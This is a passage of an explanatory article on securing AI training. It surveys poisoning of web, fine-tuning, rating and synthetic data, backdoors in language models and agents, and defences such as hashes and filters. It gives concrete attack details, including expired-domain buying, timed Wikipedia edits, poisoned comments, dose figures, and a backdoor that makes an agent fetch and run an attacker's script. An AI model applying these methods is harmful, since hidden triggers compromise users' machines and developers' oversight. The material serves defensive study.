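# Securing AI training against attack and misuse: supply chains and risk assessment

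## How a model is trained and where attackers can interfere

Securing AI training means protecting the process that turns data into a working model, and the model itself, from people who want to alter, steal or damage them. The field also includes choices developers make during training so that the finished model is harder to misuse. Many of its tools come from ordinary computer security, and others come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data.

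The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. Programmers build a network of simple connected units and show it an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network gets an example wrong. These strengths, called weights, are learned in training rather than written by programmers, and they determine the model's behaviour. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone who copies the file that holds them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

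### One model, from web pages to release

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released in late 2025. It is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage in *Olmo 3* and published the data, code and intermediate results. It is small compared with the leading commercial systems. The larger version has 32 billion weights and cost about $2.75 million in computing at rental prices, while a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. But the leading systems go through the same broad sequence of stages, and few commercial developers publish the details.

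**Data collection.** The Olmo team gathered and cleaned about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from that pool. The mix includes web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories, nearly all written by strangers. For the predecessor model, OLMo 2, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists web text, code, academic papers, mathematical web pages and proofs, and Wikipedia. Some of these were collections that other research groups had already compiled, so their suppliers include both the people who wrote the pages and the people who compiled them.

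*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some datasets are lists of links to data on other people's servers. Whoever controls a server on the day of the download decides what data it sends. A component's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. For web text, that record often has little detail.

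**Pretraining.** In this first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web, one token at a time. This stage took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the larger Olmo 3, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. The institute wrote its own training program, but it depends on PyTorch, a free software library, and on other groups' routines for some of the heaviest calculations. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, derives from one that OpenAI made. During the run, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. Each checkpoint is itself a model that an attacker could steal or replace.

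Towards the end of training, the team switched to a higher-quality mix of 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the earlier data with mathematics and code problems, questions and answers, and worked reasoning. An attacker's million tokens would make up a 59 times larger share of this mix than of the main one.

**Post-training.** A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't follow instructions reliably. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Olmo 3 learned first from example prompts with good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. The three stages together took about nine days.

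This stage involves different outside suppliers. Many developers hire people to write model answers and rank alternatives, which gives contractors and their staff direct influence over how the model behaves. Developers also use more and more synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data; Olmo 3's examples of long reasoning are synthetic. Synthetic data carries over any flaws in the system that produced it.

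**Release.** *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, sorts models into three groups by how much the developer releases. Proprietary models stay on the developer's servers, and customers send them requests. Anyone can download and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, usually without seeing its training data. A few projects, such as Olmo, publish everything, which lets outsiders, including attackers, trace a model's behaviour back to the text it was trained on.

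Once a model is released, other developers can also build on it. A company that wants a model for insurance claims, for example, will seldom pretrain one. It can instead take an open-weight model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets, and fine-tune it. The company's model then depends on an original training run that the company did not control. Researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues have shown that malicious behaviour planted in a pretrained model can survive such fine-tuning.

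An AI system's supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that developers use to build it. This list follows NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from allied cyber agencies. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, also includes people and institutions, and warns policymakers against focusing on one component at a time, as happened with training data around 2017 and model weights more recently. An AI bill of materials, which lists the data, models and software that went into a system, is an attempt to keep track of all the components.

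### What attackers want

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity changes what the model does. An attack on confidentiality takes something the developer meant to keep secret, such as weights, data or methods. An attack on availability spoils or stops training, or later denies users the finished service. Each kind can happen during or after training, and the NIST taxonomy uses this difference in timing as one of its major divisions.

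| Aim | During training | On the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Plant bad data; alter the weights or the training code | Craft inputs that cause errors or smuggle in instructions |
| Confidentiality | Copy datasets, checkpoints or methods from the developer's machines | Draw out training text or details of the model through repeated queries |
| Availability | Degrade the data until the model is useless; crash or slow the machines | Tie up the service with costly requests |

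The taxonomy does not cover the whole table. Vassilev and colleagues deal with attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave break-ins to the platforms underneath to ordinary cybersecurity. A thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies a checkpoint is therefore outside their scope, as is a saboteur who shuts down a cluster. For a developer these are as much a part of the problem as poisoned data. (The taxonomy also uses the word "privacy" where most security writing has "confidentiality".)

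In misuse, the model works as built, but someone uses it for harm, such as writing malware or planning an attack with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore classes malicious use separately from malfunction. Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower category, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get around the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a system. If a model has no such restrictions, someone can misuse it without attacking it.

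Attack and misuse require different defences. Even a model trained on clean data in a secure cluster can help a criminal. An attack can also lead to misuse, as when a thief steals the weights and removes the safeguards by fine-tuning, or when poisoned training data makes a model stop refusing harmful requests that contain a certain phrase.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns what an attacker wants. NIST's taxonomy separates it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters or the training process directly. An attacker can poison data without access to the model, but model poisoning requires either that access or a victim who downloads a model the attacker has prepared.

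Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning changes its response to a few chosen inputs. The most studied kind is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. BadNets (2017), the first published example, added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned the class to any picture with the patch, whatever else it showed.

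In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the behaviour can be anything a model might learn, such as writing slanted summaries or insecure code. The attacker usually teaches the model to associate the two during training, then presents the trigger later. If the trigger is something people type anyway, such as a company's name, an innocent user can activate the backdoor instead.

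Researchers often report an attack success rate and a poisoning rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears; if it appears in 45 of 50 such tests, the rate is 90 per cent. The poisoning rate is the poisoned data as a share of all training data, usually counted in tokens. Even a rate of one in a million would mean 5.9 million poisoned tokens in Olmo 3's main mix, the length of several dozen novels. The poisoning rate is not always the best guide to how difficult an attack is. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both small and larger models.

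### Who might attack

A threat model describes who might attack, with what access, and why. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by access alone: those who can influence a training corpus, those who can supply fine-tuning data or model updates, those who can tamper with files and packages before they reach the developer, and insiders with privileges. Access is the right starting point for choosing defences, because a control blocks a route no matter who uses it. But this classification leaves out attackers' money, patience and motive, which determine how likely an attack is and how long it will last.

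Anonymous web contributors have the least access and the lowest costs. They can publish a page, edit a wiki or upload code, and hope that a developer collects it and the filters let it through. The documented cases are old and involve simpler systems. In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after users corrupted it in less than a day. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these incidents, note that all three systems kept updating on new input after release, so attackers could study a live system before feeding it data. They also judge poisoning difficult to carry out in the real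 world because it requires some control over training. Someone who poisons the web for a future pretraining run has no live system to study and no say over when the run takes place or what it includes.

Criminals seeking money can sell stolen weights or customer data, or hold them for ransom, and can use a booby-trapped model file to get into the network of whoever opens it. A supplier may deliver a tampered component because it is dishonest or because someone else has broken into its systems. Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to gain. An engineer may be able to read the data stores, change the training code and copy checkpoints as part of the job.

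States can use any of these routes. They can fund a long intrusion, recruit an employee or pressure a company within their jurisdiction, and they may want a rival's model for its military or economic value more than for what it would sell for. Few developers can expect to keep out the most capable states. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer can expect to stop.

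### Why tampering during training is hard to see

A reviewer with enough time can find malicious code in an ordinary program because specific lines do the harm. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, acting together, so there are no such lines to find. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit these weights as they often can open-source software.

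Inspecting the data instead is easier in principle, because people can read it. But one person reading Olmo 3's main mix at 300 tokens a minute, without sleep, would need about 37,000 years. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, which a careful attacker tries to evade by writing text that resembles the data around it. Sherman finds that access controls, monitoring and encryption would deal with many of the risks to AI data but would not adequately address poisoning and backdoors. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders away from a developer's files, but poisoned web text arrives in data that the developer chose to download.

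Standard tests of the finished model usually catch crude attacks, such as poisoning that degrades overall performance. A backdoored model can pass these tests because they do not contain the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. Repeating the training for comparison is expensive, and the resulting weights may differ even if nobody tampered with either run, because training involves randomness.

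A more basic difficulty is that the training algorithm learns a backdoor in the same way as any other pattern in the data. A model that replies in French to messages in French has also learned to change its behaviour on a cue, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a welcome cue from a hostile one. One theoretical result in the NIST survey shows that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Defenders therefore have to assume something, for instance that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the dataset, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Goldwasser and colleagues have described backdoors that are provably undetectable. Whether anyone could plant one in a working language model is an open question. If someone could, inspecting the finished model would not reveal it, and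 the developer would have to rely on controlling who can access the data, code and weights during training.

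## Poisoning the web data used for pretraining

In most early research on poisoning, researchers put bad data into the training set themselves and measured its effects, without studying how an attacker would get it there. An outside attacker has to place text where a developer will collect it, get it past the developer's filters, and teach the model something that later training doesn't erase.

### Two ways into a dataset

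In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways that a person with little money and no inside knowledge could poison web data used for pretraining.

One attack exploits datasets that are only lists of links. Large image datasets often consist of links with captions, because storing the pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Users may download the pictures years after the list was compiled. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can replace its pictures, though not the captions. This is called split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address.

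"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that buying enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets would have cost less than $60 a year per dataset. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that share is about 40,000 images. Older lists have more expired domains, which accounted for 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.48 per cent in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. New lists are also vulnerable, because domains can expire while a list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released in 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images.

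To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought some of the domains, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then swapped images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The team also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind, and found only a domain speculator serving advertisements.

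Attackers can also poison sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes complete copies instead, twice a month for the English edition. The copying follows a published schedule and a predictable order, so an attacker can change an article shortly before it is copied. The copy keeps the change even if editors undo it on the site within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues, who called this frontrunning, used past copies and 18 months of editing records to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest figure was 25.3 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and they expect limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

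Even so, a much less successful attacker could alter thousands of articles. The effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens depends on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Until 2025, experiments on poisoning pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. In Olmo 3's main mix, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, which few attackers could write and place online. On this assumption, poisoning gets harder as training sets grow.

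Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained three models per combination, for 72 in total.

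The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training.

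The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion used to train the smallest. The attack affected both models about equally, even though the poisoning rate differed more than twentyfold. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

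The team chose gibberish, a mild form of harm, because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions shows up only once the model has learned to refuse them. To check a second behaviour, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen predicted success far better than their share of the data, but each sample had less effect when the samples were packed closely together. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

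Further training on clean data slowly lowered the German backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 steps. How fast it fell depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and found no rule for which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German behaviour, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size. But success dropped almost to zero when all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning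 and a long stretch of clean data followed.

Souly and colleagues also tried to remove the German backdoor with a stand-in for safety training, in which they trained the model to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor from Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the training opposed exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, which might also remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with them, but they have no comparable reason to train against a behaviour they haven't thought of.

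### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a far more dangerous behaviour and followed it through all of post-training. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by typing commands into a terminal. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorised command lets them run anything on the user's machine.

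The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. Post-training followed the same stages as Olmo 3's and used only clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the name of an AI company, ordinary text that could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything further.

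The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once, reasoning that an agent in real use will meet the trigger many times. For the largest model after all post-training, this happened on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the ordinary-text trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare string. On a single try, the success rates were 50.9 and 1.8 per cent, respectively. Across three repetitions, the 32-try results were fairly similar for ordinary text, from 87.9 to 96.7 per cent, but ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent for the rare string.

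Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary-text trigger, the figure for the largest model averaged 30.2 per cent straight after pretraining and 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training, because the model had learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. The two later stages hardly changed the figure. In at least one of the three runs it was only 1.3 per cent before post-training, so a developer who tested that model then would probably have found nothing.

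Other tests would not have revealed the poisoning either. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. When they were sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the largest model reached only 3.2 per cent with the ordinary-text trigger and zero with the rare string. The higher figures came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose, as technical notes might. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a habit of response, which later conversations overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a fact, which nothing in clean post-training corrects. Nobody has confirmed this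 explanation, but the result is bad for defenders because prose is also harder to filter out.

### Comparing the doses

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is high. It came to 100 million of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. The team also tried much lower rates. One of these, 0.0005 per cent, came to 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

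| Experiment | Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | Fixed phrase | 250 | 420,000 | Reliable gibberish, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Ordinary text | 250 | 50,000 | 0% |
| | 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |
| | 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
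| | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 20.8% |
| | 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% |
| | 4 billion | Ordinary text | About 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% |

*For the agents, the result is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the command after all post-training. The two rows with 100 million tokens average three runs; the other agent rows are single runs.*

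With about half a million tokens, one backdoor worked reliably and the other worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The agent issued the command in about one in 1,400 individual tries. This is still a real effect, because the same model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But the five agent runs that used only 250 documents showed no effect, at any size or with either trigger.

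The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains their results. The agents had to reproduce one exact command, while the other models could output any nonsense. Only the agents went through post-training. The agent documents were also shorter, so 2,500 of them contained about as many tokens as 250 of the others. The figure of 250 is therefore a finding about one simple behaviour, and a risk assessment shouldn't treat it as a general threshold.

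Single runs at low doses are also very noisy. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8 per cent and the larger one 0.8 per cent. With ten times as much poison and two and a half times as much text overall, the smaller model averaged only 4.0 per cent. The most useful experiment would have tested the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion weights with intermediate numbers of documents. The team tested only 250 and about 500,000, so nobody knows how many the stronger attack needs.

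### Poison in public comments

Buying domains and timing edits give attackers access to particular sources, but most pretraining text comes from broad crawls of the web. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection used to train Olmo 3. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examined how attackers could reach the rest of the data by posting automated comments under articles and blog posts on other people's sites.

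The researchers estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training set by multiplying the chances at each step. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of such pages and ran the copies through the published Dolma 3 software. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained passed all the filters. The estimated chance is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.

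An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would thus have to try about 190,000 random pages and post on the roughly 6,500 that accept comments. Spammers already work on this scale. But the estimate leaves out moderation and hidden defences against bots, because the team posted nothing on real sites. The attacker might also need more than 250 pages, because the test comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, against 1,680 tokens for the documents in the gibberish experiment. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need more than 8,000 surviving comments and over six million attempts.

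The same method showed that attackers cannot use online advertisements to poison pretraining data. Advertising networks insert the ads after the page loads, so they never appear in the text saved by crawlers like Common Crawl's.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data poisoned with controlled amounts of short questions and answers that favoured one brand over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The aim was to create a general preference that needed no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the pretrained models chose the favoured brand about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did, regardless of size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, this gap fell to 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

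Larger models kept less of the poison's effect in the brand experiment but more in the agent experiment. The amount of poison can't explain this difference. In the brand experiment, the training data grew with model size, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest and still lost more of the effect. The three agent models were all trained on the same 100 million tokens. Counting the best of 32 tries doesn't explain the difference either, because single-try success also rose with model size, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent for the ordinary-text trigger.

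The trigger is a more likely explanation. A preference between brands affects every answer about those brands, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can shift a model's opinions and manner generally. A triggered command stays dormant during clean training, so the training doesn't counteract it. If larger models are better both at absorbing fine-tuning and at retaining rare associations, that would explain both trends. But the experiments also differed in their post-training data and in the form of the poison, and their size ranges barely overlap. Settling the question would require training the same models with both kinds of poison. Until then, neither trend can safely be extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

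### General damage

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (September 2026), measured how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoning rate rises. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and defined the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity:

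Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The measurements roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a determines how much a filter reduces the damage. Removing half the poison reduces the damage by half when a = 1, by three quarters when a = 2, and by only 29 per cent when a = 0.5.

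Simple theory predicts a = 2. Training brings a model close to a point where its error is lowest. A little poison moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and the error grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the error varies smoothly with the poisoning rate. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so this smoothness assumption must fail in real training.

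The researchers suggest that the cause is rare, extreme examples, which carry much of what there is to learn. A method that ignores these examples misses part of the signal, but giving them weight also gives weight to poison. If the method cuts examples off at some limit, raising that limit shrinks the loss from ignoring rare examples at a rate β and increases the influence of the poison at a rate γ. The best compromise yields a = 2β/(β + γ), which is below 2 and need not be a whole number. The researchers proved this in a simplified regression model. It remains a hypothesis for language models, where the length of training would play the role of the limit.

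C and a both changed with the size of the model and during training, so a developer can't fit the law to a small run and use it to predict the damage to a large one. The law also describes only average performance on clean text, not whether a backdoor works. The poisoned agents' benchmark scores matched those of clean models, which shows that a dangerous backdoor can leave this kind of average almost unchanged. The experiments used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and the researchers warn that the law may not hold at very low rates.

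### Defences during collection

The most direct defence against changed pages is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The compiler of a list publishes a hash for each item, and the downloader discards anything that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The researchers also built the check into the program that accounted for about three quarters of the downloads they had logged. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies recommended such checks in joint guidance on AI data security.

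Rejecting items whose hashes have changed also discards harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other images still online had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Some fingerprints ignore small changes, but an attacker can craft an image to fool them. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older face datasets had published hashes for years, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. A matching hash proves only that an item hasn't changed since the compiler listed it, so it doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned by then. Signed datasets, which add proof of who compiled the data, have the same limit.

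For sites like Wikipedia, the remedy is to take away the attacker's control over timing. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism, so the researchers estimate that about 90 per cent of articles would be safe. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each copy by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the number that survive to a fifth. Neither measure stops an attacker who restores the edit from new accounts, picks articles that few people watch, or writes something false that looks reasonable.

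The open web has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if many separate sites carry it, but an attacker can easily use automated comments to post the same claim on many sites.

In the Dolma 3 test, deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, did not affect whether planted comments survived. The software compared whole documents, so it treated 250 different articles with the same comment under them as 250 different documents. Comparing individual passages could catch the repetition, but attackers can have a language model word every copy differently, and the documents Hu and colleagues used varied widely in topic and style.

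Quality filters remove much of the poison, but mostly by accident. In the Dolma 3 test, they discarded 94.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments that reached them and 92.8 per cent of the pages with ordinary comments, because they were selecting for good prose. An attacker can compensate by posting more. If a filter removes nine pages in ten, ten times as many attempts will get the same number through. A filter built to detect poison would have to catch nearly all of it, because a small number of documents can do harm. Poison written in plain prose with an ordinary trigger is also hard to detect.

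Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. They recommend more specific measures, such as stripping out comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, or comparing successive crawls and treating newly added comments with suspicion. Site owners can require accounts and limit how fast people post. Each measure limits one route of attack, and stripping out comments also removes useful discussion. A developer who can't be sure the data is clean has to test the finished model for hidden behaviour as well, and Hu and colleagues advise checking an agent's commands before they run.

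Some models are also less protected than others. Developers who publish their data sources and filters let attackers test attacks in advance, as the comment study did. Models for smaller languages are vulnerable because an attacker's text competes with less other text and because their training sets rely more on Wikipedia. By the 2023 estimates, 22 of the 35 non-English editions examined were easier to poison than the English one.

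## Poisoning the data and environments used after pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and developers usually know where it came from: a contractor, a public dataset, another model, or a program that simulates tasks. Unlike with web data, they can question a contractor about what it supplied. But each supplier also has more influence, because a few hundred examples can make up a noticeable share of the data. Most suppliers can add to the data but can't change the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers most often assume an attacker with this same level of access.

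### Example answers

At the start of post-training, a model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors and volunteers write some of these answers, and developers take others from public datasets or generate them with a language model. A dishonest contractor can submit poisoned examples. An outsider can contribute them to a dataset that accepts submissions, or break into an honest supplier's systems. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade training data, has already suffered a breach.

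An attacker may not need many poisoned examples. Souly's team backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90, and Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack that takes as few as 90. That is few enough to slip into a crowdsourced or contractor-supplied dataset without triggering volume-based alarms.

A reviewer would probably notice an answer that recommends a crime, but examples that look harmless one by one are harder to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. Clarke and colleagues found that training a model on risky financial advice made it misaligned on every prompt they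 tried, giving answers its developers would not want on subjects unrelated to money. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when all the examples are benign, so a developer can't conclude that somebody poisoned the data just because the model starts answering harmful requests.

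### Human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can mark harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contains a chosen phrase. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers highly when the prompt contains the phrase, and the language model learns to write them.

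In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested whether this attack could plant a universal backdoor, a single phrase that makes a model comply with any harmful request. According to Clarke and colleagues, the attack failed when less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned, which is about 5,000 in a set of 100,000 comparisons. The threshold is probably this high because the poison has to survive two rounds of training, first in the reward model and then in the language model. It applies to one ambitious behaviour in 2023 models and may not hold for current models or narrower aims.

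### Text written by other models

Developers often have one model, the teacher, write training examples for another, the student. The supplier of this data is whoever built the teacher or wrote its instructions. A malicious supplier could have the teacher write openly bad examples, but a more unusual attack is also possible.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from text written by a teacher model, even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these lists sometimes acquires the obsession, and may answer with a cat pun when asked for its favourite animal. Researchers have reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and have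 also produced it in smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which suggests that the patterns carrying the trait are largely model-specific. An attacker therefore has to know which base model the developer will fine-tune and use that model to write the data. This is easy if the base model is open-weight. The training algorithm also matters. Clarke and colleagues got no transfer in one of their experiments when they replaced the usual algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight, with a simpler one.

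*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. Clarke and colleagues also saw a trait transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Gemma model, but in most of those runs the trait had disappeared by the end of training.

Filtering the text doesn't reliably help, since the text may contain nothing for a filter to detect. Diluting the data seems more promising. In an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, a trait almost stopped spreading once a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without that trait.

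### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that dilution can make poisoning more effective when the poisoned examples share a trigger. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a student model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. The student trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

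Longer training doesn't explain the difference. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the diluted mixture took, still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German output reached at most 4 per cent.

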